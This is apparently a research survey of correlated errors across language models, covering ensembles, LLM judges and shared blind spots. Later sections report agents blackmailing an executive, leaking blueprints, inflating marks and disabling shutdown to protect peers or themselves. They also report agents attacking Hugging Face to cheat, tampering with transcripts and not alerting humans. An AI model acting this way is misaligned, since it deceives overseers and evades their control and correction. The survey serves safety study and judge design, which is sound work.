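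Programs that fail different tests can still have the same fault. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs, including 34 wrong solutions to a problem about finding which values on a grid were connected. Those 34 failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring where the values were.

Choosing programs by consensus can also fail when a correct one is available. In tests of ten models, *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) found that consensus often picked popular but incorrect solutions, which it calls the popularity trap. A perfect selector could have solved up to 83% more problems than the best single model. A selection rule that favoured diversity consistently did better than consensus and reached up to 95% of what a perfect selector would have achieved.

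### Unanimous and split votes

A panel that can't beat its best member may still show which answers to trust. On MATH-500, Liu's four models all agreed on 85% of the problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On the AIME problems, they agreed on only 16 of 60 but were right on all 16. Unanimous answers were less reliable on OlympiadBench, where 92.5% were right, and on GPQA, where 20 of 26 were right, or 20 of 23 if the three doubtful markings are set aside.

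Unanimity is good evidence when the models worked separately and there were many possible wrong answers. It can also be useful evidence on multiple-choice questions if the panel is large. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95% of the time. But the models were unanimous on less than a third of the questions, and each question required 15 calls.

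A split vote is often more useful, because it shows the user which answers to recheck. Liu's models disagreed on about 75 MATH-500 problems, which included about 20 of the panel's 22 errors. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, Liu ran the models' programs on the same inputs and counted two programs as agreeing if their outputs matched. The panel's chosen program was wrong on 8 of the 17 problems where the models split and on 7 of the 147 where they agreed. Someone who rechecked only the split cases would have found just over half of the errors by examining about a tenth of the problems.

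Liu also tested a cheaper method that asked two models first and consulted the other two only when the first two disagreed. It matched the accuracy of the full four-model panel with an average of 2.2 calls per problem on MATH-500 and 3.2 on AIME 2024, where disagreements were more common.

How much agreement to require depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) examined the votes of 28 models on four tasks and found that requiring unanimity let through fewer bad items but rejected more good ones. That trade-off might suit a team merging code into a payment system but not one sorting routine support requests.

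Agreement is much weaker evidence once the models have seen one another's answers. In the estimation study, teams of five copies of one model revised their estimates twice after reading their teammates' responses. The typical spread within a team fell by 93%, and for most models at least three of the five copies usually ended on the same number, but each model's consistent error on a given question barely changed. Anyone using agreement as evidence should therefore record the answers before discussion begins.

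## Tests of models that judge other models

A model that oversees another usually reads the other's output rather than answering the same question itself. This judge may pick the better of two responses, mark an answer right or wrong, or score an essay against a rubric (a list of criteria). Developers use these verdicts to rank and train models, so a mistake that several judges share can end up in the next model.

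### Nine judges and four datasets

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge labelled 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets, in which 100 people had labelled every item. Each also chose the better response in 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a preference task. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how accurate the majority would have been if the judges' errors had been independent.

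| Dataset | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item on average. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, so all nine gave the same wrong label on 29 items. On the other 22 of the 51, they split between the two wrong labels. About 1 unanimous verdict in 11 was therefore wrong, compared with about 1 in 5,000 if errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, for which the majority was right on only 63.1% of items.

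Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. The three pairs with the most correlated errors were all made up of judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step, their errors became more correlated (0.46) and their majority vote became less accurate (69.2%).

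Kohli also tried to improve how the votes were combined. Dawid–Skene estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes alone, and another method gives more weight to judges that did well on items with known answers. The best result from either was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid–Skene raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 11% of the gap to independent judges. A third method gives less weight to judges whose errors duplicate those of others. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%, so an operator could not rely on it.

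### Items on which people disagree

Many of these errors are arguably not errors, because language inference involves many ambiguous sentences. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. On 22, less than half of the annotators chose the label counted as correct.

Ambiguity explains part of the result, but Kohli controlled for difficulty and found that the judges' errors also overlapped on items that people found clear. For comparison, Kohli estimated that ten labels drawn at random from the annotators of an MNLI item are worth 5.8 independent votes. Ambiguity therefore removed less than half of the ten people's votes, while the nine models lost three quarters of theirs. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because individual annotators' careless slips also make their errors less correlated.

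RewardBench addresses the objection more directly because each pair of responses has a fixed correct answer. It is also the only one of the four tasks where the models judge responses instead of labelling sentences. The judges were much more accurate on it than on MNLI, but their errors were slightly more correlated, and their majority vote made about 60% more mistakes than Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. This may be partly because all nine judges leaned towards the response labelled A. Kohli randomised the order, but the shared bias would still push the judges towards the same mistake whenever B was better.

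Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested the objection in another way. They ran 32 models on the same three language-inference tasks and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, no more than Kohli had found with nine. They then compared the panel's votes with the full spread of human opinion instead of a single right label. If 60 annotators chose one label, 30 another and 10 the third, the ideal panel would divide its votes in the same proportions. On this measure, the 32 models matched human opinion about as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. Allowing for disagreement makes the panel look better, but even an unlimited number of similar models would match human opinion no more closely than about four people would.

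Li and colleagues also found that the most accurate judges did not make the best panel. Starting with the top five or seven judges, they replaced one or two strong but redundant members with judges ranked 15th or lower. The panel's majority vote became 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. They chose the replacements using the same items they used to measure accuracy, so some of the improvement may be luck.

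### Judges from 2026

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* repeated the preference test with newer models, on 400 pairs from the second version of RewardBench.

| Panel | Average judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
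| All six large models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| The six large and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In some of those cases, the answer key may be wrong instead. Kohli avoided this version of RewardBench because some of its answer keys came from a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude.

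The three-judge panel with the fewest effective votes also had the most accurate majority, so the number of effective votes is a poor way to choose a panel. Its majority was accurate mainly because each judge was, and voting added only about a point. Adding the five small judges to the six large ones doubled the effective votes and raised the majority's accuracy by 1.5 points. That whole gain could come from eliminating ties, which are possible with six judges and which the study counted as mistakes.

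Voting did worse on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 71%, but their majority vote reached 68%. The mixed panel of eleven did best, with 71.3%.

Researchers who ignore the correlation can also reach false conclusions about which of two systems is better. Ten judge models that each compare the same 100 pairs of responses produce 1,000 votes, but on only 100 pairs. In one example from the study, a test that treated the votes as separate evidence gave a score of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. A test that treated each pair as one observation gave 1.52. On the type of question where this mattered most, 28% of the comparisons were significant only when the test counted every vote separately.

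### How a shared wrong answer earns a mark

Suppose a judge can answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and it marks another model by comparing that model's answers with its own. The other model is right on 60 questions, of which the judge also gets 55 right and 5 wrong. On another 15 questions both are wrong, and on 9 of those they choose the same option. (This is 60%, the average that Kim and colleagues found on Helm.)

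Suppose a judge model accepts an answer only if it matches the judge's own, and the tested model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The judge accepts 55 of those correct answers and rejects the other 5, but it also accepts 9 wrong answers that match its own. The tested model therefore scores 64%, when its true accuracy is 60%. The score is too high by the number of shared wrong answers minus the number of questions that only the tested model got right, which here is 9 − 5 = 4 percentage points. A second model that got the same questions right, but shared only 3 wrong answers with the judge, would score 58%.

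By this arithmetic, the judge underrates a model stronger than itself. A model that is right on 90 questions, including 12 of the 20 that the judge gets wrong, can score at most 86%. A perfect model would score 80%. The correlation between errors inflates weak models' scores. If errors were independent, the judge would underrate the weaker model too. That model would be right on about 12 of the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, share about 3 wrong answers with the judge, and score about 51%.

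Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real data when they used the answers of each company's most accurate model on Helm as the answer key for grading other models. Every judge tended to overrate models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and to underrate stronger ones.

### Judges favour models that err as they do

A judge model that reads an answer might detect mistakes that simple matching would miss. Goel and colleagues had nine such judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families mark free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. The 39 models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, and the researchers used those answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge, measured by CAPA.

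Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is justified, because accurate models both resemble accurate judges and write more correct answers. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it remained significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

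Shared wrong answers could produce the same result even if the judges neither recognised nor liked anything about the similar models. The control for accuracy is also imperfect, because a model's multiple-choice accuracy may differ from its accuracy when it writes the answer itself. Goel and colleagues also did not change any model's similarity to see whether its scores changed.

### The confident errors of cheap judges

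A judge with a very different design might fail on different items. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with two "decision models", Jev from TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity. These models return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, and they cost far less to run than a chatbot. The paper compares them with ordinary language models on 5,003 rubric judgments that people had also made.

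One test used the 12 errors that Jev had made most confidently in each of seven sets of items with rating scales. It compared Jev's ratings of these 84 items with those from GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These three judges gave the same wrong rating as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). The expected figure was 50%, based on how often each judge gave that rating to other items with the same criterion and the same human rating.

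Paying for a better judge made little difference. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all from their companies' higher-priced tiers, repeated Jev's confident errors 95% of the time and Decider's 80% of the time. The cheaper judges repeated Decider's confident errors 86.5% of the time, and the expected rate for both groups of judges was about 48%.

The human ratings may be partly responsible for the shared errors. Jev made 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of them. The judges also worked from rewritten rubrics that may have left out conventions the raters followed, so some shared errors could be reasonable readings of the same incomplete instructions. Distillation is another possible cause of Decider's shared errors, since its published training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label synthetic examples.

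The overlap limits how much accuracy can be gained from a common way to save money, in which a cheap judge keeps the verdicts it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger one. This can beat the stronger judge's accuracy only if the cheap judge keeps some items that it gets right and the stronger judge would have got wrong. On most sets, Rao and Callison-Burch could match the best language model for less than half its cost. But with the cheaper language models as the second stage, no combination beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the test items.

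### Self-preference and preference leakage

Many studies have found that judges favour their own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most of the measured bias comes from question difficulty. Questions that a judge answered wrongly are often hard for it, so it may also have trouble recognising the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. They therefore compared how often a judge chose its own wrong answer with how often it chose another model's wrong answer to the same question.

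On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answer over a better one 35% of the time. It chose other models' wrong answers about 29% of the time, so only 6.5 points could be self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty about the right answer accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance once they corrected for it. This is only partly reassuring for oversight, because a judge that accepts wrong answers to questions it cannot solve is a poor check even if it treats every author alike.

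Some self-preference seems to be real. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Telling the judges the source of each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names would give little protection.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, got a different result on a task where the judges scored selections, not written text. The self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. When selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. The two studies could be reconciled if the medical judges responded to something in the wording or content of their own answers, which remains when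 the names are removed.

The preference extends to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Pombal and colleagues that found judges favouring models from their own family even when following a rubric. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges also favoured student models trained on synthetic data from the judge itself, from a model that the judge descended from or had given rise to, or from another model in the judge's family. A company that distils from another company's model and then uses that model as a judge could get inflated scores without anyone intending it.

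### When another judge does help

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) reported that a panel of models did better than a single judge, which seems at odds with Kohli's result. They replaced GPT-4 as a judge with three smaller models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) and measured agreement with human judges by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the panel scored 0.763 and GPT-4 scored 0.627. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much.

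But Kohli compared the panel with its own best member, and by that standard the two studies largely agree. Haiku alone scored 0.749 on Natural Questions, and it beat the panel on HotpotQA, 0.873 to 0.867. GPT-4 was also an unusually weak baseline on Natural Questions, where telling it not to overthink raised its score to 0.725. The judges also saw a reference answer to each question and only had to decide whether the model's answer matched it, so a false belief shared by all three would do less damage than in Kohli's tasks, which had no reference answer.

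A panel can still outperform each of its members. The three small judges' combined ranking of chatbots had a correlation of 0.917 with the public's ranking, compared with 0.883 for the best single judge. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

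Weaknesses shared by the solver and the checker also matter less when checking is easier than solving. Someone who cannot find the factors of 8,051 can still multiply 83 by 97. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that a checker from another model family was often more useful than the solver itself or a model from the solver's family, and that the benefit shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. Stronger models were worse at checking their own work but better at checking the work of other families. So although strong models share more of their errors on exams, a strong model from another family may still be the best available checker for problems that are easier to check than to solve.

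Differences between models also help in training. In weak-to-strong training, a small supervisor model labels data for a larger student. This setup imitates people supervising an AI more capable than they are. Goel and colleagues found that students gained more when they and their supervisors made different errors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy between supervisor and student.

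The researchers also looked for knowledge that the students had gained from the supervisor. For comparison, they trained each student on correct labels and selected the test questions that it still got wrong but the supervisor got right. Students trained on the supervisor's labels got 42% of these questions right. Some of those answers might have changed in any retraining, but the result suggests that a weak supervisor can teach a stronger model things it would not learn from correct labels alone. The supervisors had at most 3 billion parameters and the students at most 9 billion, so the effect might differ in leading models.

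### Checks that don't rest on a model's opinion

A test suite or a proof checker applies fixed rules, so a false belief that every model shares cannot change its result. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) used a proof checker to test GPT-5.2 as a judge. Several models had translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof, and GPT-5.2 had graded the translations. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation of a statement and rejected another's.

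For nine of those ten pairs, Claude Opus 5.5 agents proved in Lean that the two translations were equivalent, either by unfolding definitions or by matching up their assumptions and conclusions. One of GPT-5.2's two verdicts on each of these pairs must therefore have been wrong. The translations in one pair were identical word for word, yet GPT-5.2 had graded one copy 10 and the other 2. It did not matter whether Claude shared GPT-5.2's blind spots, because Lean's checker would have rejected a faulty proof.

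*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) added two less demanding checks to the same kind of translation. One compares numerical values in the original with those in the Lean version, and the other looks for statements that are vacuously true, for instance because their assumptions contradict each other. These checks found mistakes that every language-model judge had missed, and the method had the lowest error rate among the translations it accepted. But the numerical check works only on statements that a computer can evaluate, and both checks can miss a translation that covers fewer cases than the original.

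Tests of programs have a similar weakness, since they catch only the faults their inputs trigger. Many of the missile-interceptor programs that coding agents wrote passed their first tests but failed later.

A proof checker also cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistical learning theory in Lean, three wrong statements passed several rounds of AI review. Each time, the agent kept leaving gaps in the proof and suggesting more drastic rewrites until a person constructed a counterexample to the statement. The project's developers now recommend that a person review every statement before an AI tries to prove it, and that the statement be rechecked if the AI repeatedly fails to finish the proof.

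## Agents and deployed systems that fail together

Agents can do harm that a model answering exam questions can't, such as leaking a secret or sabotaging a task, because they send emails, change files and run programs. Models from different developers may misbehave under the same conditions, and one model may also fail to report another's misconduct. The second failure matters more to an operator who uses one model to check another, because the checker rarely faces the same conditions as the agent it checks.

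### Sixteen models in the same scenario

The best-known test of the first claim is Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), which put 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in the same simulated office. Each model played "Alex", an AI that oversees a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. In the main scenario, Alex had instructions to serve American interests, but the company was adopting a global strategy. Alex then read that Kyle, an executive, would replace it that day with a system that favoured the new strategy, and that Kyle was having an affair. Nobody told the models to blackmail Kyle, but the emails implied that honest persuasion would fail and that Alex could not reach anyone in time who could overrule him.

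Anthropic then tested the two pressures separately. One version kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict over goals. A different scenario kept the conflict but guaranteed that Alex would not be replaced, and had a supposed rival company that shared Alex's goal ask for confidential military blueprints. The table gives the results for nine of the models, each tested 100 times per scenario.

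| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leaking blueprints: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

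When Anthropic removed both pressures, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick, once in 100 runs. The models therefore misbehaved under broadly the same conditions, so their failures are dependent even if chance decides each run separately. If 1 in 1,000 of the situations an agent meets were like the main scenario and the rest were like the controls, Claude Opus 4 would misbehave in 0.096% of situations and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 0.095%. Both would misbehave in about 1 situation in 1,100, because the same rare situations set off both. If their failures were independent, the figure would be about 1 in 1.1 million.

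The models differed widely, however. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle in 80% of runs when its goal was at stake and in none when it faced only replacement. Qwen3-235B rarely blackmailed him but usually leaked the blueprints. Across all 16 models, the correlation between the rates of blackmail in the main scenario and of leaking is only about 0.46, so an operator who picked a model for its good behaviour in one scenario could find that it behaves badly in another.

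### How far the scenario can be trusted

Anthropic largely accepts the objection that the scenario was contrived. It deliberately closed off the harmless options, and it placed the affair and the replacement plan so close together that a model might have taken this as a cue to use the affair. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use when it published the results.

Anthropic repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave. The same prompts also made Gemini and GPT-4.1 misbehave, which is stronger evidence of a common weakness than if Anthropic had tuned the prompts on every model. But Anthropic did not look for scenarios in which the other models misbehave and Claude does not, so the misbehavior rates cannot show which developer's models are safest.

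Models may also behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. In one version, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. The model wrote that the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs, and it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of those. It wrote that it was in an evaluation in 64.8% of runs, and it blackmailed Kyle in 6.5% of those. Artificial scenarios may therefore understate the problem. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour, and Anthropic warns against firm conclusions.

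None of this shows how a second model would behave as a checker. A Gemini model reviewing Alex's outgoing email would not face replacement, and its goals would not conflict with the company's strategy. Its position would be closer to the control condition, in which there was almost no misconduct. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7, helped by a simple text search, to read the transcripts and classify which ones contained misconduct. This model had itself blackmailed Kyle in 65% of runs of the main scenario, yet it flagged a great deal of blackmail by other models, including other Claude models. So a model that misbehaves under pressure can still report the same misconduct when asked to look for it.

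### Models that protect another model

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the second claim, and used newer models. In its experiment, a model had to do a routine job that would lead to the shutdown of another AI agent. In one task, the model marked 20 of the other agent's answers, which the researchers had designed to fall below the pass mark. In another, it moved files off a server that was about to close, with instructions to take only files updated in 2025 or later. The file containing the other agent's parameters dated from 2024, so following the instructions meant leaving it behind.

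The model also received information about its past work with the other agent, including a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Nobody asked it to protect the agent, but all eight models tested did so in some runs, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. They inflated the agent's marks, switched off the shutdown process, complied only when told that someone was monitoring them, or copied the agent's parameters to another server. Rates reached 99% in some conditions but were typically lower across the many combinations of model, task and relationship.

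All eight models also acted to protect themselves, so the behaviour in Anthropic's study persisted beyond the models of early 2025. The two sets of rates aren't comparable because the tasks were so different. According to the researchers' own newsletter, *Agentic AI Weekly* (Berkeley RDI, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time when another agent was present but rarely did so alone.

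*Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026) independently repeated the tests on five of the models. In most scenarios it found the same pattern, with more protection for agents that had a better record, but the rates were less consistent. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results from their published ones when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their set-up unchanged, perhaps because Google had updated the model.

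The replication gives reason to doubt that the models are loyal to other AIs, as the name "peer-preservation" suggests they are. One of its tests replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job if the mark was too low. The four models tested protected the person about as much as the AI, with no significant difference. Critics had already objected to describing the behaviour in human terms. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) quotes Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute, who thinks it more likely that "models are just doing weird things". Berkeley RDI also uses the term to describe what the models did, without claiming that they have genuine intentions.

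An inflated mark does an operator the same damage whatever its cause, but inflating a mark to protect another agent is a different problem from a shared blind spot. In the replication's runs where Kimi K2.5 protected the other agent, its written reasoning almost always mentioned a conflict with its instructions and then justified ignoring them. A judge like this may detect a failure and still not report it, so choosing a judge from another company would not necessarily help. Withholding whose answers the judge is marking, or what a low mark will lead to, might help because the judge would have less reason to adjust the result.

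Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes refused the task outright and called the shutdown unethical. Such a refusal could still obstruct the operator, but the operator would notice it, whereas an inflated mark looks like a normal result.

These experiments don't show that one model would hide another's misconduct. The agent in the marking task had performed badly, but it had not leaked a secret or broken a rule. Berkeley RDI argues that a model used as a monitor might be reluctant to flag failures or recommend shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) raises the same worry about companies that have one agent manage and assess others. Both extend the result to cases the experiment did not test. A direct test would show a checker from one developer a serious violation by an agent from another, give it a clear way to report the violation, and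 count how often it did so.

### A thousand agents from one developer

In July 2026, some agents saw others break the rules on a large scale, and almost none considered telling anyone. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

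Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat instead. They hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain information about how the test was scored. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that it was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent declined because it considered the activity malicious. Another blocked a plan to email a researcher for access, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it.

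METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did so. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. Others raised concerns on the message board, where only other agents would see them. This is direct evidence that agents can see misconduct without reporting it to a human. But nobody had assigned these agents to monitor the others or given them a clear way to raise an alarm, so their behavior may not predict how an agent with that job would act.

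The incident shows that many instances of one model may provide little independence. An operator could not have relied on these agents as separate safeguards against one another. About 95% of them ran on the same internal OpenAI model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar instructions, worked on similar tasks and read one another's messages. Participation grew rapidly after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and at least one agent cited its peers' involvement as a reason to continue. In fault-tree terms, the model, the faulty tasks and the message board were all possible common causes.

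Many of the agents also wrongly believed, after reading a paper about the test, that software would examine their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and METR believes that the agents could have earned full marks with answers they had already worked out by cheating. Instead, they spent days on elaborate ways to fool the check they expected. Hundreds of agents repeated the false belief to one another, but their agreement was not evidence that it was true.

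The incident is much weaker evidence about models from different companies. Both models came from OpenAI, and METR did not compare them with another company's model in the same situation, so a Claude or Gemini agent might have joined the attack, ignored it or reported it. METR also studied transcripts that OpenAI had selected mainly because the agents had used the message board, so the high participation rate doesn't apply to the many agents that never found it.

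METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that Anthropic reported agents escaping their restrictions to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. These observed incidents usefully complement Anthropic's simulated office scenario, but they come from different tasks and levels of access, and nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were for comparison. They show that agents from every major AI company can fail, but not that they would fail at the same moment.

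### When the reviewer comes from the same family

METR used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to review the transcripts because they were too long for people to read. These reviewers made errors that the human investigators took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code under a harmless-looking description. The reviewer's account did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second agent that METR had check the account suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

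METR found no specific evidence that the reviewers had lied, but it could not rule this out. Its figure for agents that considered alerting a human depends on the same reviewers. A model from another developer might have been less lenient, or it might have had the same trouble with long and confusing transcripts. Running both models on the same sample, and having people check some of their findings, would have helped to distinguish leniency from trouble with the transcripts.

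A reviewer from another company would still have depended on the same records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the record show a command or result that differed from the real one. The examples METR found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents meant to fool the automated scoring, not people. But more thorough tampering could mislead every checker that read the transcript, however different the checkers were. Records that agents cannot alter would protect against this common cause of error better than another model would.

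### Shared weaknesses in products

A shared wrong answer can also become a security problem. A coding model might tell a programmer to install a package, a ready-made piece of software, that does not exist. An attacker who learns the invented name could then publish malicious code under it. A second model that tends to invent the same name may miss the mistake when it reviews the program. Looking the name up in a public directory would expose the mistake only until the attacker registered it. How many companies one attacker could reach this way depends on how often different coding models invent the same names.

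Researchers were studying failures shared across deployed systems before language models became so common. In 2023, Toups and colleagues studied what happens to people when many organisations rely on similar systems. The component-sharing hypothesis in this research is that systems built from the same parts tend to produce similar outputs. A person rejected by one system may then have little chance of being accepted by the next.

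Kim and colleagues used the résumé ratings from their study of correlated errors to simulate hiring. Each of up to 20 firms picked one of the study's language models at random, used it to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% (0.75^20) would have got none. Just six firms ranking at random would have left out about 18% (0.75^6), close to the share left out by 20 firms using language models.

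If 20 firms each picked one of 20 models at random, some would pick the same one, and they would use about 13 different models on average. This overlap alone would leave about 3% of applicants without an interview, so most of the 20% comes from similarity between the models' rankings.

If all 20 firms had judged the applicants perfectly, they would all have interviewed the same 25% and rejected the other 75%. The 20% who were rejected everywhere therefore include both applicants who were a poor fit for the job and applicants whom the models all underrated. The simulation also gave every firm the same job description, while real applicants can look for jobs that suit them better. This may be one reason the result looks worse than that of Gorecki and Hardt, who found that 50 models rarely all rejected the same person.

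Kim and colleagues also cite an argument by Peng and Garg that applicants can benefit on average when all firms use the same model. Firms that agree about applicants will make several offers to the same people, who can choose the job they like best, while the total number of people hired stays about the same. Someone whom every firm rejects because of the same mistake does not share in that benefit.

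Insurers have a related worry, since one fault could produce claims from many customers at once. In November 2026, Zurich Insurance and the University of St. Gallen published a report based on 50 expert interviews held between July and September. Levi (2026) summarised it for the Russian broadcaster Kommersant FM in *Разные ИИ-сервисы могут совершать одинаковые ошибки* ("Different AI services can make the same mistakes"). The experts warned that companies could face similar failures even when they buy AI services from different suppliers, because the services may rely on the same model, similar data or similar decision-making principles.

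Such a fault might go unnoticed for some time while the services kept running. It would then surface at many companies as complaints, lawsuits and claims for compensation, and insurers would pay repeatedly for a single failure. The report warns that the losses could exceed what the insurance market can cover. This is expert judgment rather than a count of past losses, but the scenario is plausible because two products with different names may send their questions to the same model, and their errors could then be almost identical.

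The report advises companies to find out which models and technologies their suppliers use, and to choose which decisions an AI system may make alone. It also recommends checking in advance whether staff could reverse the system's decisions, replace the service or switch it off without stopping essential work. Unlike a second AI service, a tested way to work without AI would still be available if every supplier's model failed at once.
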